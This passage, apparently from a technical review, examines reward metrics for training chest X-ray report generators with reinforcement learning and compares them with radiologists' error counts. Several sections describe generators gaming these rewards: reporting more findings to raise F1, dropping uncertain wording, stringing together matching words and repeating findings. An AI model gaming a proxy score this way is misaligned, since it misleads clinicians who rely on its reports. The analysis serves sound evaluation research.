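RadGraph F1 corrects some weaknesses of the label score. It penalizes the wrong size or side and the omission of "no pneumothorax". It also penalizes calling the effusion "possible", since an uncertain observation does not match a present one. But a report that denies the effusion altogether, which gets a label score of 0, still gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.50 because it shares the words "pleural" and "pneumothorax" with the reference report.

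### Synonyms count as errors

"Minor left pleural fluid" means much the same as "small left pleural effusion", but it scores no better than the report of a large effusion on the wrong side, because the reward compares words and "fluid" doesn't match "effusion". If the generator had changed only that word, the simple score would have been 0.8. The complete score would have been 0.6 because "effusion" occurs in two of the five relation items, so the complete variant can penalize one synonym twice.

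Such differences are common in real reports. The *RadGraph* package's usage example compares a reference report that mentions an "et tube" with a generated one that mentions an "endotracheal tube", which is the same device. Similarly, if the extractor treats "2 cm" as an entity, "2.5 cm" and "9 cm" count equally as mismatches.

Miura and colleagues added BERTScore to their training reward partly to recognise synonyms, such as "bilateral" for "left and right". Delbrouck and colleagues trained with both BERTScore and RadGraph F1. Adding BERTScore can reduce the penalty for a paraphrase, but the RadGraph part of the reward is still higher when the generated report uses the same words as the reference.

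RadGraph F1's sensitivity to wording matters more under GRPO, which can magnify small differences in reward. If eight correct reports differ only in whether they say "stable" or "unchanged", RadGraph F1 can still score them differently, and the generator learns which word radiologists prefer at the hospital that supplied the reference reports. CheXbert labels would probably give all eight the same reward, which is better in this case.

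### Every match has the same weight

The reports that radiologists annotated for training RadGraph contain about 29 entities on average. If a generated report copies a reference report with 29 different entities but gets one wrong, its simple score is 28/29, or 0.97. The score is the same whether the error turns an absent pneumothorax into a present one or replaces "mild" with "minimal", even though the first could lead to an unnecessary chest drain and the second would probably not affect the patient's care.

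RadGraph F1 changes in smaller steps than label F1, so it gives GRPO more differences in reward to learn from. But the size of each change depends on the number of words and relations in a statement rather than its importance. If each word is a separate entity, "mild bibasilar linear atelectasis" adds four entities to the score, while "pneumothorax" adds one. A generator can therefore gain more by describing a minor finding in the radiologist's words than by detecting a dangerous one.

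Changes since an earlier X-ray get no special weight either. "Increased effusion" and "decreased effusion" differ by one modifier, but the first suggests that the patient is getting worse and the second that treatment is working. *RadGraph2* (Khanna, Dejl and colleagues, 2023) added labels for changes, including a worsening condition and the removal of a device. A reward built on those labels could give such changes more weight, but it would have to account for generators that never receive the earlier image.

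### What sets of words lose

A set has no order and holds each item only once. Suppose the reference report is "Small effusion. Large pneumothorax." and the generator writes "Large effusion. Small pneumothorax." Both reports contain the same entities, so the simple score is 1. The partial score is also 1 because "small" and "large" each still modify something. The complete score is 0.5 because it also depends on which finding each word modifies.

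Even the complete variant can confuse left and right. Compare these two reports:

*Left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion.*

*Right pleural effusion. No left pleural effusion.*

In both reports, "left" and "right" each modify "pleural", and both a present and an absent "effusion" are located at "pleural". The items record the words but not which occurrence of "pleural" they refer to, so the two sets are identical. If the model annotates both reports this way, all three variants give a score of 1 to a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side. A method that matched whole graphs and kept the two occurrences separate would detect the error.

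The reward can also fail to detect contradictions within a report, because the set can hold "effusion, present" and "effusion, absent" at once. In an example from Delbrouck and colleagues' paper, a generator trained on the partial reward wrote that there was a small right pleural effusion and, a sentence later, that there was no pleural effusion. The reference report described effusions on both sides. The second statement lowered precision slightly by adding an unmatched item, but it did not cancel the credit for the effusion.

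The reward doesn't specifically penalize repetition either. Once a report contains "pleural", writing it again adds nothing to the simple set. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a generator trained on such a reward alone may abandon grammar and string together words that are likely to match. This is another reason they combined it with BERTScore and the ordinary SFT loss.

### RadGraph-XL and unfamiliar text

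Jain and colleagues found that their model made mistakes on rarer terms such as "fat pad". More annotated reports should help, and *RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2024) added 2,300, with about 406,000 entities and relations. The new reports cover chest CT, abdomen and pelvis CT, brain MRI and chest X-rays. Only 500 are chest X-ray reports, and because these are short, they contain just 7% of the annotations. A simple rule also identifies 3,297 measurements among the entities.

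The larger collection improved extraction a great deal overall, but not on the original chest X-ray test. The table gives macro F1:

| Test reports | Entities: original model | Entities: new model | Relations: original model | Relations: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-XL test set, all four scan types | 0.744 | 0.863 | 0.453 | 0.691 |
| Original test set, 100 chest X-ray reports | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.692 | 0.694 |

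For rewards on chest X-ray reports, the tie on the original test is the more relevant result. It gives little reason to expect the new model to make the reward more accurate, although the test has only 100 reports and may not contain many rare terms.

To test the new model on unfamiliar text, a radiologist checked its annotations of 20 ultrasound reports about blood clots in deep veins. Only five of the 265 entities had critical errors. Two of these were in one report, where the model reversed the meaning of the findings by labelling "loss of phasicity" and "loss of normal response" as present when they should have been labelled absent.

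These tests all used human-written reports. A generator trained with reinforcement learning can produce text that no radiologist would write, and the extractor's accuracy on ordinary reports does not show how well it labels such text. An extraction error that is rare in radiologists' reports could become common in generated ones if it raises the reward.

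## How well the scores agree with radiologists

Raising a clinical score is useful only if radiologists find fewer errors in reports that score higher. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) tested this for four scores in *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation*. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, a news item from the group's own university, calls existing scoring systems "good but not great". Later studies reuse the radiologists' error counts, so it matters how the group collected them.

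### Six radiologists count errors

Yu and colleagues drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used only the impression sections. For each study, they searched about 185,000 training reports for the closest match on each of four scores: BLEU (which counts shared words and word pairs), BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. This gave 200 candidate reports, all written by radiologists about other X-rays. They chose close matches because random candidates would have differed so much from the references that errors would have been hard to count.

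For the ReXVal dataset, six board-certified radiologists compared each candidate report with its reference report. They counted false findings, omitted findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with an earlier X-ray that aren't in the reference, and omitted comparisons. They also judged whether each error was clinically significant.

The group measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on rankings. Take every pair of candidates and let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the higher-scoring report has fewer errors, and $D$ the number in which it has more. Without ties,

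$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A tau of 0.5 means that the score orders three pairs out of four correctly, and a tau of 0 is no better than tossing a coin. (The group used a variant, tau-b, that adjusts for ties.) The 2022 version of the study gives these values:

| Score | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 |
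| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

RadGraph F1 here is the average of an entity F1 and a relation F1, which is none of Delbrouck and colleagues' three variants.

The ranking is less certain than Yu and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.003 suggest, because 50 cases cannot determine a correlation that precisely. Those intervals are about as wide as one would expect for the average of the 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which is much narrower than the spread among the resamples. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, recalculated the correlations on the same 200 pairs and found an interval of 0.40 to 0.56 for BERTScore, and intervals that wide are too wide for the study to separate the four scores.

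The kinds of error in the selected reports differed by metric. Reports selected with BLEU averaged 0.81 false findings, against 0.43 for those selected with RadGraph F1. Reports selected with CheXbert similarity averaged 0.23 wrong locations, against 0.11 for BLEU. This is consistent with the CheXbert labels, which don't record which side a finding is on.

### The parts of RadCliQ

Yu and colleagues also compared the scores of five report generators with those of reports picked at random from the training set. All five generators scored above the random reports on BLEU and RadGraph F1. This was not true of BERTScore or CheXbert similarity, even though BERTScore had the highest correlation with the radiologists' counts. The group therefore built the first RadCliQ from BLEU and RadGraph F1 alone.

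They fitted a linear regression that predicts the total number of errors in a report:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\, z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\, z_{\text{RadGraph}},$$

where each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds its average. A report with average scores has 1.64 predicted errors, and one that is a standard deviation better on both has 0.56. The weight on BLEU is slightly larger than the weight on RadGraph F1, so more than half of a possible improvement can come from copying the radiologist's phrasing.

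The regression had an $R^2$ of 0.423 and a tau of 0.522, compared with BERTScore's tau of 0.500. Yu and colleagues calculated the regression's figures on the same 200 reports they had used to fit it. This probably inflates them only slightly, because the regression has just three fitted parameters, but its lead over BERTScore is also small.

Later descriptions of RadCliQ disagree, partly because it changed. The original score had two parts. In May 2023 the group released new code, rajpurkarlab's *CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), which replaced the calculation with RadCliQ-v1. This version has four parts: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. Xu and colleagues and a 2026 review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, list these four, while an earlier review, *Faithful AI in Medicine*, describes the two-part version. Ostmeier and colleagues include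 ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, and leave out BERTScore. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, list ROUGE in addition to the four. Including ROUGE is almost certainly a mistake, because Yu and colleagues name it among the measures they did not study.

### How GREEN counts errors

RadCliQ predicts a number of errors without identifying any of them. GREEN's language model, which has 7 billion parameters, lists them in the same six categories that Yu and colleagues' radiologists used. The score weighs them against the matched findings:

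$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}},$$

or 0 if there are no matched findings. Insignificant errors don't count.

In the earlier example, the reference has a small left effusion, the generated report has a large right one, and both say there is no pneumothorax. If the model counts the pneumothorax statement as a match and the size and side as two significant errors, GREEN is 1/3. If it also counts the effusion itself as a match, GREEN is 1/2. CheXbert F1 is 1 for this pair and RadGraph F1 is 0.6, so GREEN is stricter either way, but its value depends on how the model divides a sentence into findings.

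GREEN's formula has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. It weights all significant errors equally, so an invented pneumothorax lowers the score as much as a misplaced opacity. Errors also lower the score less when a report has more matched findings. A report with two errors scores 0.5 if it has two matched findings and 0.75 if it has six. A generator trained on GREEN could therefore raise its score by writing longer reports with more matched findings, without making fewer errors.

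Ostmeier and colleagues trained GREEN on 100,000 pairs of reports annotated by GPT-4. They produced 20,000 pairs in each of five ways: matching reports at random, deleting and shuffling sentences, running a report generator, retrieving similar reports, and using RadGraph to help change findings, sizes or locations. On ReXVal, GREEN had a tau of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error counts. This is near the top of the reported range for pairs of individual radiologists, 0.48 to 0.64, but the comparison favours GREEN because it was scored against the combined counts of six radiologists, which are less noisy than one person's.

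The model was less reliable at listing errors than at ranking reports. Its accuracy in matching the average radiologist's count was 0.34 for significant false findings and 0.38 for significant omissions. It is also slow for a reward, taking about one second per report on a powerful GPU even when reports are processed in batches.

In a separate test, two radiologists looked at each X-ray and chose between two generated reports. Ostmeier and colleagues discarded the cases on which the radiologists disagreed. In the rest, GREEN scored the preferred report higher 62% of the time (95% interval 49% to 75%), which is compatible with chance. This test comes closer to the actual aim because the radiologists could see the image.

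Ostmeier and colleagues justify GREEN partly by calling RadGraph F1's correlation with radiologists "low". Yu and colleagues report it as 0.463, second of the four scores and close to the highest. Ostmeier and colleagues give 0.47 in their text but 0.57 in their table, where GREEN's correlation is not much higher at 0.63. The intervals also overlap, at 0.49 to 0.63 for RadGraph F1 and 0.56 to 0.69 for GREEN. Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the variant of RadGraph F1 used. BLEU's correlation also changed between the studies, from 0.459 to 0.35 on the same reports, so the choice of implementation can matter more than the choice of score.

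### Weaker agreement on generated reports

ReXVal contains only impressions that people wrote. For *RadEval*, Xu and colleagues had radiologists annotate 624 reports from three generators, three reports for each of 208 studies. Most were findings sections, and the references came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K. The table sets their results beside Ostmeier and colleagues' recalculation on ReXVal, with 95% intervals. A positive number means that higher-scoring reports have fewer errors. (RadCliQ is reversed, since lower values are better.)

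| Score | Human-written impressions, all errors | Generated reports, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 (0.56 to 0.69) | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.25) |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.63) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
| ROUGE | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| BERTScore | 0.49 (0.40 to 0.56) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| BLEU | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.43) | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.02) |
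| SRR-BERT | – | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| CheXbert | – | −0.07 (−0.14 to −0.01) |

Agreement nearly disappears on generated reports. GREEN still does best, but its tau of 0.18 means it orders only about 59% of untied pairs correctly. RadGraph F1 is no better than chance, and reports with higher CheXbert scores had a slightly higher number of significant errors.

These figures may understate how useful the scores are in training, because they come from comparing reports on different patients. A complicated X-ray gives a generator more chances to make errors and also changes how many labels or entities the score can match. GRPO only compares reports on the same X-ray, so correlations within each study are more relevant. The three highest were GREEN's at 0.20, BERTScore's at 0.16 and BLEU's at 0.15. All three intervals exclude zero, but the agreement is weak.

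The within-study results by type of error help to explain the CheXbert figure. For significant omissions, tau was 0.50 for CheXbert and 0.51 for SRR-BERT, compared with 0.25 for GREEN. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, no score had a correlation clearly different from zero. A label score can therefore detect missed diseases well but invented ones poorly. A generator that names more diseases will tend to omit fewer and invent more, which could produce both results. Training on such a score could push a generator towards naming more diseases, as the F1 calculation for atelectasis and pneumonia also suggested.

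### Two perfect label scores

A case from Song, Subramanyam and colleagues (2024), in *LaB-RAG*, shows how much a perfect label score can hide. The radiologist's report describes a PICC, a long line that enters through a vein in the arm, with its tip in the upper superior vena cava (SVC), the large vein above the heart. The lung volumes are low, the lungs are clear and the heart is moderately enlarged. Two generators, LaB-RAG and CXRMate, wrote reports on the same X-ray:

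| | LaB-RAG | CXRMate |
|---|---|---|
| Line | right internal jugular catheter, tip in the low SVC | right PICC, tip in the upper SVC |
| Heart | "likely moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly" | enlarged but stable |
| Lung volumes | low | not mentioned |
| Earlier X-ray | not mentioned | compared with a previous exam |
| CheXbert F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Both reports match the reference on the only two positive labels, cardiomegaly and support devices. But LaB-RAG names the wrong device (an internal jugular catheter enters through the neck) and puts the tip in the wrong place. CXRMate gets the line right but omits the low lung volumes, which the radiologist thought probably exaggerated the size of the heart. It also calls the heart stable, a comparison the radiologist did not make. Song and colleagues judge that both reports contain substantive errors that could affect clinical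 interpretation.

RadGraph F1 does separate the two reports, and it reasonably scores CXRMate's higher. But neither 0.63 nor 0.48 shows which errors a report contains or how serious they are. Citing Yu and colleagues, Song and colleagues elsewhere equate a RadGraph F1 of 0.25 with about three major errors. That conversion is doubtful for the findings sections Song and colleagues evaluated, because the radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study counted errors only in impressions.

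### Errors in the reference report

In both ReXVal and *RadEval*, an error is a difference from the reference report. If the radiologist who wrote the reference left out a visible finding and a generated report correctly mentions it, that finding counts as false in both the score and the error count, so the two can agree even though both are wrong about the X-ray.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how often this could happen. Two radiologists examined CheXpert images for three findings, and the group counted a finding as present if either radiologist considered it definitely or probably present. The group then checked whether the original report mentioned it.

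| Finding | Present but not mentioned | Unmentioned but present |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The first column of percentages is the share of present findings that the report omits. The second is the share of reports not mentioning a finding whose X-rays show it. Requiring only one radiologist to mark a finding as present probably raises both. Some omissions are also normal practice, since a doctor who orders an X-ray in intensive care to check a tube may not need to be told again that the heart is enlarged.

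CheXbert F1 counts findings omitted from the reference report as absent, so training on it discourages a generator from reporting them. Kobayashi and colleagues instead treat unmentioned findings as unlabeled, using an adaptation of DPO called PU-DPO. A language model edits a generated report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. If the reference mentions the finding, training favours the version that includes it. If it doesn't, the finding may be absent or just unreported, so the loss has to account for both possibilities.

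Let $\alpha$ be the true share of X-rays with the finding. Let $R_p^+$ be the average loss for preferring the version with the finding on X-rays where it is present, $R_p^-$ the loss for preferring omission on those same X-rays, and $R_X^-$ the loss for preferring omission on all X-rays. The corrected loss is

$$R = \alpha R_p^+ + \left(R_X^- - \alpha R_p^-\right).$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays show an effusion but only 200 reports mention it. Ordinary DPO treats the other 800 X-rays as having no effusion, so it trains the generator to omit a real effusion in 100 of them. The corrected loss takes the loss for omission on all 1,000 X-rays and subtracts the part from the 300 with an effusion, which it estimates from the 200 with a reported one. This leaves the loss from the 700 without an effusion. The correction works only if the 200 are typical of all 300 and $\alpha$ is known or well estimated.

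In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues removed up to 30% of the positive findings from training reports. Given the correct $\alpha$, PU-DPO kept its sensitivity, the share of present findings that it reports, at about 0.76 even at the highest removal rate, while the sensitivity of ordinary DPO fell steadily. On 500 real X-rays labeled by five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings overall than DPO did, but the group considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. The correction did not help with cardiomegaly, where X-rays with unreported enlargement differed systematically from those with reported enlargement. This breaks the assumption that the reported cases are typical.

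References also mention changes since earlier X-rays that the generator never received. GREEN may count omitting such a change as an error, which the generator could have avoided only by guessing. A guess of "unchanged" would often be right in patients who have repeated X-rays. In *RadEval*, no score had a clear within-study correlation with significant invented comparisons, so the scores do little to prevent such guesses.

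### Correlation before and after training

None of these studies measured a score's agreement with radiologists both before and after training a generator on that score. They calculated the correlations on reports that people wrote or that existing generators produced. In those reports, a wrong diagnosis usually comes with wording that differs from the reference, so even BLEU correlates with errors. But training on BLEU can increase the shared wording without correcting the diagnosis, which weakens the correlation that justified the reward.

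Yu and colleagues' selection procedure applies a mild form of the same pressure, because it picks the highest-scoring report out of about 185,000. Even so, the selected reports had different kinds of errors depending on which score was used. Radiologists had written every candidate, which limited what selection could exploit, but a generator has no such limit. Suppose that existing generators almost never list two alternative diagnoses when the image supports only one. This habit would then have almost no effect on the correlation between label F1 and radiologists' error counts. If training on label F1 makes the habit common, the average score and the number of false findings can rise together.

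## Early training experiments, 2019 to 2022

Research groups began training report generators on clinical scores in 2019. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019), Liu, Hsu and colleagues rewarded agreement on disease labels. Miura and colleagues then rewarded matching medical terms, and Delbrouck and colleagues rewarded overlap between RadGraph graphs. All three groups first used supervised fine-tuning on findings sections, then reinforcement learning.

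| | Liu and colleagues | Miura and colleagues | Delbrouck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | recurrent network that picks a topic for each sentence, then writes it | transformer that takes all images of a study | small transformer with a one-layer decoder |
| Clinical reward | agreement of CheXpert labels | entity match, with or without a check for contradictions | simple, partial or complete RadGraph F1 |
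| Other terms | CIDEr | BERTScore and the SFT loss | BERTScore and the SFT loss |
| MIMIC-CXR data | 141,783 reports from a pre-release version, about 70% for training | 152,173 training reports | 152,173 training reports |
| Main result on MIMIC-CXR | label accuracy from 0.834 to 0.867 | CheXbert F1 from 44.7 to 56.7 | CheXbert F1 from 44.8 to 62.2 |

The starting points differ. Liu and colleagues' 0.834 comes from a generator already trained by reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a measure of shared wording, while the other two groups compare with SFT alone. The table reports five-label CheXbert F1, calculated from pooled counts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

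### The Clinically Coherent Reward

Liu and colleagues turned to labels because a wording score can rate "mild pleural effusion" above unrelated text when the radiologist wrote "no pleural effusion". Their Clinically Coherent Reward takes the labels that the rule-based CheXpert labeller gives to both reports and converts each into a probability that the patient has the condition. A positive label becomes 1, a negative or missing one becomes 0, and an uncertain one becomes 0.5. If $q_t$ is the probability for condition $t$ from the generated report and $q_t^*$ the one from the reference report, the reward is

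$$r_{\text{CCR}} = \sum_t \big[\, q_t\, q_t^* + (1-q_t)(1-q_t^*) \,\big].$$

Each term is 1 if both reports affirm the condition or neither does, and 0 if only one does. If the label is uncertain in either report, the term is 0.5 regardless of the other. The generator therefore learns nothing from a label that is uncertain in the radiologist's report.

Unlike F1, the reward also counts agreement on absent conditions. Suppose the reference report has an effusion and no other abnormality. A generated report that mentions no abnormality gets an F1 of 0, but this reward gives it full credit for every condition except the effusion. If the reference report will affirm a finding with probability $p$ and otherwise deny or omit it, reporting the finding earns $p$ on average and leaving it out earns $1-p$, so the generator does best by reporting a finding only when $p > 1/2$. Most abnormalities are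 rare, so this reward encourages the generator to leave them out.

Liu and colleagues added this reward to CIDEr, with a weight of 10 on the clinical part. They also trained on each reward separately. The table gives their results, with F1 calculated here from their pooled precision and recall:

| Reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr only | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.39 | 1.153 |
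| Clinical only | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.33 | 0.956 |
| Both | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.34 | 1.046 |

Clinical training raised accuracy but lowered F1. The clinically trained generators made fewer false claims but missed more than three quarters of the positive labels. Marking every condition negative, without using the X-ray, would give an accuracy of 0.828, only a few points below the scores in the accuracy column. On Open-i, where abnormalities are even rarer, the same method would score 0.911, while the three generators score between 0.916 and 0.918.

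Liu and colleagues blame the reward for the low recall and suggest optimising recall at a fixed precision instead. A co-author who had practised as a clinician also read a sample of the reports. The generator trained on both rewards tended to describe effusions, atelectasis and cardiomegaly correctly but had trouble with tubes, lines and lung lesions. The clinician could not tell whether it was better than TieNet, an earlier system without a clinical reward, and found that neither described most findings well.

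Lovelace and Mortazavi used extracted labels without reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Generate Clinically Coherent Chest X-Ray Reports*, they made the extraction differentiable so that they could fine-tune the generator by passing gradients through it.

### More findings, both true and false

Miura and colleagues rewarded an F1 over medical terms instead of label agreement, and the direction of the generator's errors changed. They trained the same generator in five ways. In the runs with an entity reward, that reward and BERTScore each had a weight of 0.495, and the SFT loss had a weight of 0.01. None of the rewards used CheXbert, so CheXbert F1 served as a held-out metric.

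Their MIMIC-CXR test set has 2,347 reports with 2,713 positive labels among the five observations. Together with the published precision and recall, this gives the approximate number of findings that each version reported correctly, reported falsely or missed, with the reference reports as the truth:

| Training | CheXbert F1 | Correct | False | Missed | CheXbert F1 on Open-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
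| SFT | 44.7 | 1,120 | 1,170 | 1,600 | 37.8 |
| CIDEr | 50.6 | 1,390 | 1,390 | 1,320 | 32.2 |
| BERTScore | 54.9 | 1,830 | 2,120 | 880 | 47.2 |
| BERTScore and exact entity match | 56.7 | 1,990 | 2,300 | 730 | 48.3 |
| BERTScore and entailing entity match | 56.7 | 1,770 | 1,750 | 950 | 47.8 |

The exact entity reward raised F1 by 12 points. The generator correctly reported about 870 more findings than after SFT, but it also made about 1,130 more false reports. Total errors, counting both false and missed findings, rose from roughly 2,760 to 3,030. F1 still rose because it does not count the thousands of correctly negative labels. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. A radiologist correcting a draft may find it easier to delete a false effusion than to notice a missing one, but a tool that sends alerts without a radiologist would produce many more false alarms.

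Training with the entailing reward, which adds the check for contradictions, reached the same F1 as the exact reward with about 550 fewer false findings. It also produced slightly fewer wrong labels in total than SFT. Miura and colleagues added the check to stop the generator from overstating disease, and these counts suggest that it helped.

The choice of measure matters a lot when judging Liu and colleagues' design, which Miura and colleagues rebuilt with CheXbert as the labeller. On their test set, the rebuilt system had the highest accuracy of the eight systems they compared, 79.0%, but an F1 of only 29.2. Reporting none of the five findings in any report would give an accuracy of 76.9% and an F1 of 0. Reporting all five in every report would give an F1 of 37.6, higher than the rebuilt system's, without using the image.

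BERTScore is a general measure of text similarity, yet it produced 10.2 of the 12 points without any entity reward. The entity rewards added 1.8 points on MIMIC-CXR and about one point or less on Open-i. They also worsened results for some findings outside the five labels. The generator trained on BERTScore alone found 34.6% of the 78 pneumothoraces in the test reports. This fell to 12.8% with the exact entity reward and 10.3% with the entailing one. The generator trained with the entailing reward correctly reported none of the 424 cases of pneumonia, compared with 16.3% for BERTScore alone. With the exact reward, F1 for lung opacity dropped from 44.9 to 17.4. Some rare findings improved (recall of fractures rose from 3.6% to 10.7% with the entailing reward), and scores for rare labels vary a lot by chance, but pneumonia and lung opacity are not rare in this test set.

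The generated text was also worse in places. One report from the entailing version contains the sentences "The lung volumes are low. The lung volumes are present." In the same case, the radiologist wrote that mild edema could not be excluded, but the generator stated that it was present. Liu and colleagues had also found that their generator repeated findings. Deleting the duplicate sentences made the reports easier to read but lowered the CIDEr score.

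### Three RadGraph rewards on one generator

Delbrouck and colleagues used the same data split, the same 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 weights and a smaller generator, with 25.8 million weights. They replaced the entity reward with each of the three RadGraph variants in turn:

| Training | CheXbert F1 | Simple | Partial | Complete | CheXbert F1 on Open-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.8 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 33.1 |
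| Simple reward | 59.4 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 46.8 |
| Partial reward | 62.2 | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 | 49.1 |
| Complete reward | 51.4 | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 | 45.3 |

The partial reward gave the best CheXbert F1, which was not part of any reward, and raised the partial score from 20.2 to 34.7. It also gave a slightly higher simple score than training on the simple score. In the paper's table, the complete reward is slightly ahead of the partial reward on the complete score, at 23.8 to 23.5, although according to the paper's text the partial reward beat it on every metric.

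Surprisingly, the most detailed reward produced the lowest CheXbert F1. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that its rule for relations is too strict. If the radiologist's report places an opacity in the "lobe" and the generated report places it at the "base", the complete variant gives "opacity" no credit because the relation points to a different word. The partial variant gives full credit because "opacity" is present and has some relation in both reports. After training with the complete reward, 20.4% of the relations in the generated reports (5,071 of 24,818) earned credit under the complete rule. After training with the partial reward, 38.7% (9,974 of 25,769) earned credit under the partial rule. A generator that rarely earns credit for a relation has little to learn from, even when a sampled report is nearly right.

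The two percentages don't prove this explanation, since a looser rule would credit more relations even in identical reports. The table is better evidence, because training on a reward normally gives a clear advantage on that reward's own score, but here the complete reward's advantage was only 0.3 points.

All the models were trained on MIMIC-CXR, whose reports come from a Boston hospital, while the Open-i reports come from other hospitals. On Open-i, the partial reward raised CheXbert F1 from 33.1 to 49.1 and partial RadGraph F1 from 26.4 to 41.2, so the gain did not depend entirely on the Boston hospital's phrasing. The model trained with this reward only slightly outscored Miura and colleagues' best generator, which had a CheXbert F1 of 48.3 on Open-i.

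Two of the published Open-i figures appear with conflicting values. The text gives the partial reward's result on Miura and colleagues' entailment score as 55.0, but the table gives 58.9. The abstract's claim of a 25.3% improvement fits the table much better, because 58.9 is about 25% above the earlier best of 47.1, while 55.0 is only about 17% above it. The table also lists 32.2 as the CheXbert F1 of Miura and colleagues' generator after SFT, but their own paper reports 37.8 for SFT and 32.2 for training on CIDEr.

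### Losses under the partial reward

Delbrouck and colleagues include the BERTScore and SFT terms to prevent ungrammatical text, a side effect of training with rewards. Their example of such text is "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". The SFT term has a weight of only 0.01, but the loss and the rewards have different scales, so the weight does not measure how strongly the term constrains the text.

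The side effects also include a loss of uncertainty. The table compares the generator before and after training on the partial reward, by type of entity and relation, in percent:

| | Precision: SFT | Precision: partial | Recall: SFT | Recall: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 29.7 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 45.5 |
| Observation, present | 26.6 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 29.8 |
| Observation, absent | 29.8 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 47.3 |
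| Observation, uncertain | 13.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Modify | 13.6 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 14.6 |
| Located at | 14.2 | 18.3 | 11.1 | 22.8 |
| Suggestive of | 9.8 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

After reinforcement learning, recall of uncertain observations fell to 0 from the SFT generator's already low 3.0%. The generator had almost stopped hedging. Of the words that the radiologists had marked as uncertain, it wrote 30% as definitely present or definitely absent. It also produced almost no correct "suggestive of" relations.

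The scoring rule probably contributes to this. An uncertain entity matches only another uncertain entity, and radiologists hedge on a given finding less often than they affirm or deny it. A generator that hedges will therefore usually fail to match, even when the image is ambiguous. CheXbert F1 misses part of the problem because it usually counts uncertain findings as positive, but the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" matters to a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics.

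The other rows are more encouraging. The median report was 25% shorter than the median reference report after SFT, but only 7% shorter after the partial reward. Longer reports mention more things, which alone would raise recall, but precision also rose for anatomy and for both present and absent observations, so length alone does not explain the improvement. The generator still linked findings to locations poorly, and fewer than one in five of its "located at" relations were correct.

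Reinforcement learning was slow for such a small model. One pass through the MIMIC-CXR training data took 7 to 10 hours, compared with 50 minutes for SFT. The complete training took Miura and colleagues about 10 days on one GPU.

### A reward from text embeddings

RadGraph's penalty for synonyms led Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, to compare whole reports as vectors. Their reward is the cosine similarity between the two reports' embeddings from CXR-BERT, a language model whose training included matching the findings section of a report with its impression. They illustrate it with a radiologist's sentence about a right lower lobe opacity, worrisome for consolidation and possibly due to pneumonia:

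| Change to the sentence | CXR-BERT similarity | Partial RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Middle lobe instead of lower lobe | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Tuberculosis instead of pneumonia | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Location left out | 0.78 | 0.50 |

CXR-BERT ranks the correct paraphrase above the versions with errors, but RadGraph F1 does not. Both scores are higher when a report names the wrong lobe than when it names none, so a generator that cannot tell where an opacity is would score higher by guessing a lobe. Naming the wrong lobe lowers the CXR-BERT score by only 0.08.

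Nicolson and colleagues trained one generator with several rewards. The CXR-BERT and RadGraph rewards each gave the best result on its own score, and CXR-BERT also gave the highest CheXbert F1. The researchers used CheXbert on validation data to choose which version of each generator to keep, so it was not entirely held out. They noticed more repetition in the reports from some CXR-BERT runs.

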